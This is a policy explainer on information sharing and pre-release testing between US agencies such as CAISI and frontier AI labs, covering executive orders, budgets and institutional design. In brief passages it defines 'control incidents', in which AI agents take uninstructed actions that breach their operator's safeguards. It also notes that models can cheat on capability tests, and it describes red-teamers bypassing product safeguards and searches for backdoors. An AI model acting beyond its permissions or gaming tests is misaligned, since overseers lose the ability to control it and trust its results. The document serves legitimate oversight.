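# How governments and AI labs of different sizes share information, and what this does for oversight of frontier AI

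## The information gap between governments and AI labs

Governments and AI developers share information through agreements, tests, reports and briefings. Officials learn what the most capable AI models can do, and developers learn what officials know about weapons, hackers and hostile states. Most of these arrangements date from 2023 or later. They concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The companies and institutes that train these models are called frontier developers, or labs. Labs own or rent the computers, employ most of the people who understand the models, and decide what to publish.

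Governments therefore start at a disadvantage. Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* says the British government wanted the country to become an AI superpower and to handle the risks safely, but lacked sight of advances in AI capabilities. They proposed a pilot scheme in which leading labs would share information with the Office for Artificial Intelligence, then the government's AI policy unit, so that officials could prepare for new risks and opportunities.

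### Why a model is hard to judge from outside

A lab usually has a new model for weeks or months before the public does. During that time, its staff use the model for their own work, such as writing code and running experiments. This is called internal deployment, and some models are never released outside the lab. Outsiders can study only what the lab has released, so their knowledge lags behind its newest models.

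Things can also go wrong during internal use. In October 2026, three US agencies issued guidance on this, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. ("Super intelligence" has been the federal government's official term for AI since September 2026.) The agencies were NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency; the NSA, which collects electronic intelligence; and CISA, which helps to defend civilian networks. They define a control incident as one in which AI agents, meaning models with tools that let them act on their own, take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach their operator's rules or safeguards. Such an incident can happen during development or testing and may affect no one outside the company. If so, no outside victim or customer can report it, and officials hear of it only if the lab tells them.

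Testing models is the obvious way to narrow this gap, but it is slow and expensive. Testers cannot determine a model's abilities from its design, so they have to try it on tasks. A tester who writes poor prompts or gives the model no tools will underestimate it, so a failed attempt is poor evidence that the model cannot do the task. Tests can also overestimate a model, because it can earn a high score by cheating, for instance by finding the answer instead of working it out.

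Uplift, the added ability that a model gives a person, is the most expensive thing to measure. A typical study needs two groups of volunteers, one with the model and one without, a task long enough to resemble real work, and experts to grade the results. To study the risk of biological weapons, researchers also have to design a harmless task that requires similar skills. The methods are still unsettled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduced a draft guide on November 24, 2026, and NIST is taking comments on it until February 22, 2027. A government that wants results by the time a model is released has to start well before then, which it can do only with the lab's help.

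Labs also have legitimate reasons to keep their own results private. A detailed evaluation can show competitors what a new training method achieved and show attackers where the safeguards fail. Some information that makes AI systems safer also helps people build stronger ones. But a lab might also withhold a result because it is embarrassing or would delay a launch, and outsiders cannot easily tell which reason applies.

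### Two flows of information

Labs can tell governments about capabilities, incidents and plans. Knowing what models can do lets officials judge a threat. Reports of incidents and near misses show how models and safeguards fail in practice. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend ten voluntary practices, the ninth of which is "Notify Government". Plans are easy to overlook. If a lab intends to release a model that is good at finding software flaws, the operators of power grids and hospitals need enough warning to repair their systems before the release.

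Governments can also tell labs about threats, such as a foreign intelligence service trying to steal a model. They hold classified knowledge of weapons and cyber operations that a lab cannot lawfully obtain by itself. Suppose a model gives a detailed answer about a nuclear device. The lab needs to know whether the answer is correct, because a correct answer may be disastrous and a wrong one harmless. The people who can tell hold security clearances, and explaining their judgment could reveal a secret. One option is for government specialists to question the model themselves and give the lab a verdict without the reasons. The lab then has to act on a judgment it cannot check, much like officials when a lab assures them that a model is safe.

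In the United States, different government bodies hold these two kinds of knowledge. The labs' main contact is CAISI, the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the office's newest name, CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security and coordinates with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. Those other bodies hold much of the secret knowledge.

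The infrastructure for moving information between labs and governments is partly physical, but most of it is people and paperwork. It begins with a named office, so that a lab knows whom to call when it has something to report. Standing agreements settle confidentiality and liability in advance, so lawyers do not have to negotiate them for every test. CAISI also has such agreements with organizations that are not labs. NIST lists a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, and a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, on evaluating AI at the point of purchase. Both sides need staff with security clearances, because officials cannot give a classified briefing to a lab where nobody is cleared to hear it. Secure computers let officials run a valuable model or handle classified test questions with less risk of a leak. Standard reporting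 forms make incidents comparable across labs.

The last component is a set of rules on who may see what. Cybersecurity agencies already use one, the Traffic Light Protocol, in which the sender marks a document with a colour. Red restricts it to the individual recipients, amber to their organisation and, in some cases, its clients, and green to a wider professional community. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is marked "clear", which lets anyone pass it on. But these marks are a convention between people who trust each other, and they do not replace the legal protection that a trade secret or a classified document needs.

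### Cooperation and oversight

Cooperation here means a lab gives information voluntarily. Oversight means a public body has the power to check what a lab tells it, demand what the lab has not offered, and correct what it finds wrong. The two are easy to confuse because the same officials may do both, using the same documents.

CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, and it issues no licences. A lab can let CAISI test one unreleased model and refuse access to the next. If a test goes badly, CAISI can warn the lab and inform other agencies, but it cannot forbid the release. This cooperation does not amount to oversight, but officials may learn a great deal from it because engineers tend to speak more freely to people who cannot punish them. However, labs choose what officials see, and those with something to hide have the most reason to be selective.

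Oversight can also exist without cooperation. A legislature may require labs to file reports with an agency that has no staff who can read them critically, and labs that resent the requirement may answer each question as narrowly as the law permits. The agency then has legal power but very little understanding. An agency may also have one oversight power without another, such as the authority to demand a document but not to act on it.

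Official language often blurs the distinction between oversight and cooperation. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, covers government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for members of Congress, describes the order's aim as "voluntary national security oversight" that stops short of licensing. Labs may decline to take part, so the process is cooperation, even if officials benefit from it.

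### Four kinds of lab

How much a government can learn, and how, depends on the kind of company it deals with. The largest developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, hold most of the knowledge officials want because they have the strongest unreleased models. They also have lawyers, security teams and government-relations staff who can negotiate agreements and support visiting testers.

Smaller labs, such as Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto, train general-purpose models with far fewer people and much less computing power. Their models are usually less capable than the leading ones, but a good idea can close the gap quickly. A small lab may then have a model of national importance but no employees with security clearances. Working on a government test also takes time from the engineers who are building the next model.

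Open-weight developers publish a model's trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it. Prominent examples are the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek. Governments can test these models without asking the developer for access. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after its release on June 16, 2026. But officials get such a model only when everyone else does, and if they find a danger, no one can recall the copies already downloaded. Officials also can't learn from the published parameters what the developer is training next.

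Startups that build on other companies' models make up the largest group by number. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, built its product on models from OpenAI and other developers. These companies know little about how the developer built the underlying model, and they cannot report on its training. But they see how it behaves with customers, including failures that its developer did not find in testing. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their incident practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy them.

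Some companies belong to more than one group. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, and Google releases a family of small open-weight models while keeping its large ones private. A rule that sorts companies only by size will therefore treat some very different activities the same way.

### From the 2023 commitments to CAISI

In July 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. Eight more companies, including Cohere, joined in September. The commitments were not legally binding, and companies have kept them unevenly.

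President Biden made some reporting mandatory on October 30, 2023, with Executive Order 14110. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president require information from industry. Developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of their safety tests. The order gave the department no power to stop a release. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. The rule was still a proposal on January 20, 2025, when, according to the Congressional Research Service, President Trump rescinded the order.

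The AI Safety Institute continued to operate after the repeal. The Biden administration had announced it in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. In 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to models before release, and it tested a model jointly with its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its future was uncertain after the change of president. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described an office that had been bracing for changes and had been left out of an AI summit in Paris. An early draft of the renaming announcement kept most of the institute's responsibilities, and the proposed name still contained the word "safety".

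In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop interpreted the change as a turn away from safety and toward rapid development, but judged the office's main role "more or less the same". NIST confirmed that the center would stay within the agency and act as industry's primary point of contact in the US government. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie also presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. The office's later work supports that reading, since it continued to test models and sign agreements.

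The office's second renaming came from a government-wide change in terminology. President Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026, to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that agencies were to use the new term in official communications. The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Within about two weeks of the order, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name on October 12, and the office used it in the incident guidance of October 16. CAISI here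 refers to the office under both names.

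## One government office as the labs' point of contact

A lab that needs something from the US government can turn to at least half a dozen agencies, and a small lab may not know which one to call. A common proposal is for all labs to deal with a single office whose staff understand AI and can find out what other agencies know. The United States adopted this idea on paper on June 3, 2025, when the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* named CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government".

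The role is narrower than the title suggests. The statement covers contact about testing and joint research on commercial AI, and does not mention incident reports, stolen models or warnings about hackers. Labs can also contact other offices, since CAISI is only the "primary" contact. CAISI has to coordinate with other departments and the intelligence agencies, but a Commerce Department announcement cannot oblige them to reply. The department repeated the phrase in a later bulletin about testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST still uses it on CAISI's web page.

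Besides testing the labs' models, CAISI helps write voluntary standards, compares American models with foreign ones, and looks for hidden "backdoors" in models from rival countries. It also represents American interests abroad against what the department calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so it argues overseas on behalf of the same labs whose models it tests.

### What the office would do with a question

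The office would first give a lab's question to an official who knows enough about AI to ask for missing details, such as which version of the model the lab tested and what tools the model had. That official would then work out which agency could answer it. A question about a nuclear device would go to the Energy Department, one about an attack on a power grid to CISA, and one about a foreign spy to the FBI.

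The official would also have to protect the lab's material by sending each agency only the part it needs, recording who opens it, and running any unreleased model on a secure computer.

Finally, the lab would get one reply. This is the hardest step because agencies may disagree, and someone then has to settle the disagreement or explain it to the lab. Larger agencies may ignore an office that has no standing among them.

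The government would benefit too. If three labs ask about the same strange behaviour in one month, a single office will notice, while three agencies that each receive one question probably won't.

Events in spring 2026 showed what happens without such an office. Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. In May, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wrote that the White House had hastily assembled a task force and that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. IFP says officials had had more than a year of warning that models were approaching this level of capability.

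### CAISI's money and staff

CAISI is very small for the job. Federal Budget IQ's *fy26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes the 2026 spending agreement, in which Congress allowed "up to" $10 million for CAISI and required "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research as a whole. IFP puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which was spread over 2025 and 2026.

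UK AISI's annual budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of November 8. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending.

IFP also estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. Most of that would pay for people. IFP assumed a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover other running costs. For the 184 employees IFP recommends, this comes to about $65 million. Overhead adds 10 percent, which brings the total to $71 million. Outside contracts add 10 percent of that total and computing adds 8 percent, which makes $84 million.

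By the same formula, CAISI's present budget of $15 million could pay for roughly 33 people. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, enough for about 59. That is close to the $26 million that IFP estimates for a "limited" CAISI. An office of that size could run basic tests and serve as a contact for joint research, but it would have little expertise and could not do much to protect labs from theft or to build AI incidents into industry standards.

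Even that money is uncertain. The government's temporary funding expires on December 11, 2026, and Congress was still negotiating the 2027 budget in November, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

Few people in Washington defend CAISI's current budget. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. He added that testing experts are hard to recruit because companies pay them more. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), from the free-market Manhattan Institute, also argues that CAISI has the right focus but too little capacity. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, has suggested a budget of $50 million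 to $100 million a year.

### Three designs for a stronger office

People who want a bigger CAISI disagree about its legal basis, its powers and whom its director should answer to. In an August 2026 report on AI systems that do AI research, IFP calls $84 million and 184 staff a minimum and says CAISI's autonomy matters more than its size. Under its proposal, CAISI would have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official, so that a warning would not have to go through NIST and Commerce first. CAISI could also sign contracts with labs to support safety work, for example by paying for computing time, and advise on export controls.

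IFP proposes that Commerce lead the government's work on frontier AI and that the president confirm this role in future executive orders. CAISI would supply tests and analysis to the agencies that manage each risk: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for biology, the NSA and CISA for cybersecurity, and the Treasury for finance. IFP chose Commerce partly because it already houses NIST's laboratories, the government's leading semiconductor experts and the bureau that controls chip exports.

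OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint published on June 2, 2026, calls for a permanent CAISI with powers set out in law and a director who reports to the Commerce secretary or another cabinet member. CAISI would hire under rules like those for CHIPS for America, the federal semiconductor programme, and lab employees could serve short tours in government. It would have access to classified computers, and national security agencies would lend it staff and data.

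Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would take on new duties only as it gained the people and equipment for them. Once it was ready, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the lab could release the model anyway. OpenAI would be among the companies evaluated, so it has an interest in these limits. It also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks.

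The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a more detailed proposal in Congress, would write CAISI into law and give its director 27 duties. It is a discussion draft, also dated June 2, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. CAISI could also charge fees to labs with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and pay experts up to the vice president's salary, well above the ordinary federal scale.

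The draft would also give CAISI more influence inside the government. The White House would have to include CAISI's director in any interagency process on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. But the law establishing CAISI would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved an Obernolte bill on June 25 to put CAISI into law.

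| | CAISI in 2026 | IFP | OpenAI | Obernolte and Trahan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money per year | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | At least $84 million | "Sufficient", no figure | $100 million, plus fees |
| Staff | About 33, by IFP's cost formula | 184 | No number; faster hiring | No number; higher pay |
| Director's access | Through NIST and Commerce | Direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official | Reports to a cabinet member | Takes part in White House AI policy; may write to the National Security Council |
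| Power over labs | None | None proposed | Mandatory tests, no veto | Licenses private auditors; refers cases to the attorney general |
| Duration | No term in law | Left open | Permanent | Three years |

The draft's secrecy rule could matter more to labs than the money. CAISI could not publish what a lab told it without the lab's consent, and the public could not obtain the information under freedom of information law. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use the information to regulate the activity it concerns, so a lab could admit a weakness without supplying evidence against itself.

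This protection could also help a lab that behaves badly. The draft does not say whether a regulator could act on the same fact after learning it from another source, so a lab might rush to tell CAISI about a problem to keep regulators from acting on it. CAISI would also license the private organisations that audit labs, and it would review their findings and refer possible violations to the attorney general. The same document could therefore be both a confidential disclosure and an audit record, which could lead to long legal disputes over which rule applies.

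### Government staff inside labs

IFP also proposes letting CAISI place its own employees inside frontier labs, where they would learn about major research projects, internal deployment and how each company treats risk. They can see things that testing a model on a set of tasks doesn't show, such as which experiments staff are excited about, how often staff skip a safety check, and what they plan to train next. They would also know whom to ask when CAISI needs an answer.

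The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already does something similar. It stations inspectors at power plants and rotates them so that they don't grow too close to the operator. But those inspectors work for a regulator with legal powers, while CAISI's staff would be there at the lab's invitation. The lab could leave them out of a meeting or ask CAISI to take them back. IFP doesn't specify what they could read, how long they would stay or what they would have to keep from their colleagues at CAISI. These details matter because CAISI also deals with the lab's competitors.

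Staff numbers are another constraint. Stationing two people at each of five leading labs would take ten of CAISI's roughly 33 employees, but only ten from a staff of 184. Smaller labs would probably get an occasional visit or a named official to call, which may suit them better because a permanently stationed official would take up more of a small team's time.

### How the work is divided now

In practice, several agencies share the work. Commerce has CAISI and its testing agreements, and handles most of the government's regular contact with labs. The NSA has classified knowledge of cyber operations, and CISA works with the companies that run power grids, hospitals and water systems. The Treasury deals with banks. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office points out that Executive Order 14409 gave tasks to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. IFP later asked that future orders make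 Commerce's lead role clear, which suggests that the existing orders had not.

Two White House officials also have a large part in this: Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. In October, Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information that Lutnick had invited both of them to manage CAISI jointly with Commerce about six months earlier. The June letter from Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, fits that account. Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, rather than Lutnick, to ask about reports that CAISI had to stop publishing its test results.

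President Trump added another body, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, 2026. The task force coordinates federal work on AI and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of its four named members comes from the Commerce Department. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

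The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that one of its leaders, Michael, is to build a system for labs to give early warning of breaches and other problems. Two others, Clayton and Cairncross, run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI chief executives signed in September. The task force also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. Its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

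CAISI remains the official point of contact while a Pentagon official builds a separate channel for urgent news. The two could work together if a report to one reached the other automatically. No one has publicly explained how that would happen.

### One question, two routes

Suppose a lab with 60 employees is testing an unreleased model, and the model writes a working attack on software that runs water-treatment plants. The lab wants to know whether the software's maker already knows about the flaw. It also needs to know whether the model is now a covered frontier model under Executive Order 14409, which it can't work out alone because the threshold is classified.

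With a single office, the lab deals with one official and signs one confidentiality agreement. The lab calls CAISI and sends the attack over a secure connection. The CAISI official passes the technical details to CISA, without the lab's name, and asks whether the flaw is new. Specialists from CAISI and the NSA test the model on a classified computer, and CISA asks the software's maker to prepare a repair. CAISI then tells the lab in one letter whether the flaw is known, whether the model is covered, and what the government would like the lab to do before release.

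Currently, the lab may start with CAISI because NIST's web page says to do so. CAISI can test the model's unclassified abilities, but the lab may have to contact CISA about the flaw and the NSA about the threshold. If the software belonged to banks, the Treasury would have an interest too. If the model had launched the attack without instructions, the lab might also need to use Michael's reporting system. Each agency may want its own forms and its own agreement, and their advice may conflict. A large lab can divide these calls among several people, but in a lab of 60, the engineer who found the problem may have to make them all.

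Helpful officials can shorten this route by forwarding messages and calling people they know. But the single-office route isn't ready either. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology critique of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan (2026) notes that CAISI would need staff with the right clearances and channels for other agencies to contribute to its tests. Khan says these do not yet exist in usable form, and that sharing secret material may be harder than collecting it.

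### CAISI and the White House

The White House has meanwhile drawn CAISI closer. In the October report that Reuters relayed, an unnamed White House official said the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Two former government officials told the Associated Press, in a story published on November 8, that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the story does not name. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions.

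Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, who agree on the direction of the change. The AP's sources described an informal request, while The Information's described a planned move. Neither account shows that anyone altered a test result. But an informal arrangement is hard to check, because there may be no published order saying who can instruct CAISI's staff or see the labs' material.

CAISI was also in a weak position to resist. A new director lost the job within days in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

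Critics told the AP that politics could influence decisions about risks such as biological weapons, and that officials might soften findings to please the tech industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make such policy. Others thought working closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. IFP and OpenAI want CAISI's director to have access to senior officials for a similar reason. But their designs would keep CAISI as its own institution, whereas the reported plan would move some of its senior people out.

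### The case against a single office

An office that works with the same few companies every week may come to judge problems as they do, which economists call capture. Khan thinks OpenAI's design is open to capture because CAISI would develop its tests with the labs and rely on measurements they supply. Whoever decides what counts as a dangerous result has more influence than the people who write the law around that definition. CAISI would also have to recruit from the labs, since few others have the skills, and some recruits would later go back.

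Khan recommends safeguards rather than keeping the labs out. She says CAISI should publish its methods, have independent experts check them and keep the final say over their content. Staff should stay out of decisions about former employers and wait before taking jobs with companies they have tested. These safeguards would be useful in any agency. Dividing the work among agencies also creates a risk of capture, because a lab that dislikes one agency's view can look for a friendlier agency.

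Political control is harder to guard against. A president who wants to keep CAISI quiet has to replace only one director. A law would help by setting CAISI's duties and requiring reports to Congress, and the Obernolte and Trahan draft does both. But the draft lets the Commerce secretary choose the director and doesn't protect the director from dismissal. Splitting the work among the NSA, CISA, the Treasury and Commerce would mainly protect against one bad appointment, because all four answer to the same president.

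The third danger is that a single office can fail. It may lose its director or its funding, or a hacker may steal several labs' secrets in one break-in. It may also have too much to do. OpenAI would add CAISI's duties in stages, but Khan still worries that CAISI would have to build several new functions at once that rest on immature science. If CAISI fell behind, OpenAI's deadline rule would let labs release models before CAISI had finished evaluating them.

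Supporters can reply that labs could have one point of contact without the government putting all its expertise in one office. The NSA, CISA and the Energy Department would keep their own specialists, and CAISI could record who has each file without holding them all. Labs could still call CISA or the FBI directly in an emergency. The case for having one office receive questions is therefore much stronger than the case for having it judge every answer. An office that receives questions would need far fewer than 184 people, but it would need a presidential order requiring other agencies to reply by a deadline. The Super Intelligence Force could recommend such an order before its 120 days end.

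## Government testing of models before release

Testing is the best-established channel between CAISI and the labs. A lab gives officials access to a model before release, they test it on dangerous tasks, and the lab gets the results while it can still change the model. Executive Order 14409 added another process in June 2026. It covers only models with advanced hacking abilities, and the director of the NSA makes the main decision.

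### From agreement to release

A lab first signs an agreement with CAISI. CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It announced three more on May 5, 2026. By then it had renegotiated the first two to match the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements allow joint research and testing before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the 2024 agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

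The lab then gives the testers access to a model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. An ordinary version may refuse to plan a cyberattack, which shows that its safeguards work but not whether the model could plan one. Without the safeguards, testers can measure what a criminal could do after getting around them or stealing the model. Testers also need the ordinary version, because most attackers will have to get past its safeguards.

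Officials can use a model through a service that the company controls, or run a copy inside a government system. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) describes both arrangements. With a company service, the lab keeps the model's parameters on its own computers but may be able to see the testers' questions. A government copy keeps the questions private, but officials then have to protect the parameters from foreign spies. Access through a company can also stop suddenly, as when parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during a dispute between the company and the administration over export controls.

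CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which officials need when a test question itself contains secret information about a weapon.

CAISI focuses on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, whose members include the NSA, the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST.

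OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, show what a cyber test involves. The model had to write exploits, which are programs that attack a computer through a flaw in its software. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on a test called ExploitBench, which uses known flaws. But Astra's training data might have included information about those flaws, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All 20 were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

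Government testers need fresh questions for the same reason, and keeping a test secret is one way to have them.

After the tests, the officials tell the lab what they found. The lab may repair a flaw, strengthen a safeguard, limit who can use the model, or change nothing. If it makes a repair, the testers should repeat the attack, since a fix that stops one version may not stop a slightly different one. The lab then decides when to release the model.

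### What the tests have found

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on leading unreleased models. NIST's total appears to include tests done after release, so the number of pre-release tests is unclear. The total also doesn't show how many tests found a problem or led a lab to change something.

The clearest published example is the testing of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. CAISI found two unknown security flaws in it and built a demonstration attack that got past its protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which summarises an update by OpenAI. Meanwhile, UK AISI tried to get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It worked to a weekly schedule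 and had tools that the public did not, so OpenAI could soon learn whether a change had helped.

These cases show that government testers can find problems a well-funded lab has missed, and that a lab will act on them. But the account comes from OpenAI, which had good reason to publicise a problem it had fixed in a day. A flaw in a product is also easier to fix than a dangerous ability. Engineers can patch a security hole, but a model that can explain how to make a pathogen more infectious may need retraining or much stricter safeguards.

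CAISI has published more about foreign models. Besides the assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, NIST lists a later item on GLM-5.3, released on August 14, 2026. Z.ai publishes its models' parameters, so CAISI has fewer trade secrets to protect. The public therefore gets government findings on Chinese models more readily than on the American models CAISI sees before release.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

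Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) required the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) to create a new testing process within 60 days. They had to consult the Commerce Department (through NIST) and several White House officials.

The departments' first task was to develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. They also had to set the score or other threshold that makes a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department. Officials share the assessments with labs "as appropriate", so they can withhold the details.

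The departments also had to design a voluntary framework under which a lab can ask whether a model it is developing is covered. If so, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The framework has to protect the lab's confidential information and intellectual property, guard against hackers and dishonest insiders, and limit how officials use the model. The lab and the government also choose the trusted partners together.

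The 30 days therefore end when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order does not define the window as 30 days before public release, though news reports often describe it that way and the framework itself may define it that way. The order also sets no minimum or maximum time between the partners' access and public release.

The NSA may have to test a model to find out whether the order covers it, but the order provides the 30 days of access only for covered models. Officials could start with the lab's own test results, or the lab could give them access to the model earlier. The order doesn't specify whether this earlier testing would count toward the 30 days.

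Section 3 of the order ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security explains that this concedes less than it seems to, because a president cannot lawfully create a licensing system without authority from Congress, and the order does not invoke any existing law that might supply it. The clause still makes it harder for officials to claim later that the order gave them such a power. Labs may not feel free to refuse, however, since the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models ten days after Trump signed the order.

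Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, argued that a lab can decline to hand over a model but cannot stop the NSA from designating it a covered model (Breaking Defense, 2026). The NSA could, for example, test the model after its public release. The order attaches no penalty to the designation, but customers and other agencies might treat a covered model differently if they learned of the designation.

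### The framework of August 2026

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished its framework for evaluating AI models on time. The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The framework is unclassified, but the White House has not published it, so most of what is known comes from people briefed on meetings with companies on August 4. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended.

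Axios' *Scoop* (2026) has the fullest account of the framework, which defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model (one whose parameters the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The classified threshold may supply some of the missing detail, but labs can't rely on a number they haven't seen. Many companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework.

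During the 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log everyone who did. These are sensible precautions, particularly if the lab has removed the model's safeguards. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review.

The White House encouraged labs to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. A lab can change a model a great deal in the last weeks of training, so test results from an early version may be wrong for the final one. But testing a nearly finished model leaves the lab less time to fix what officials find.

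It is not clear how much anyone has used the framework. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in late August that the agency was having many conversations with labs. He did not say whether any lab had given the NSA an unreleased model, and Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operating. Labs had shared models with the government before release without using the framework. Google said in July that it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber.

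### One launch under three different windows

The window in the signed order was a compromise. A draft that Trump had planned to sign on May 21 allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR. Trump rejected the draft hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, raised concerns.

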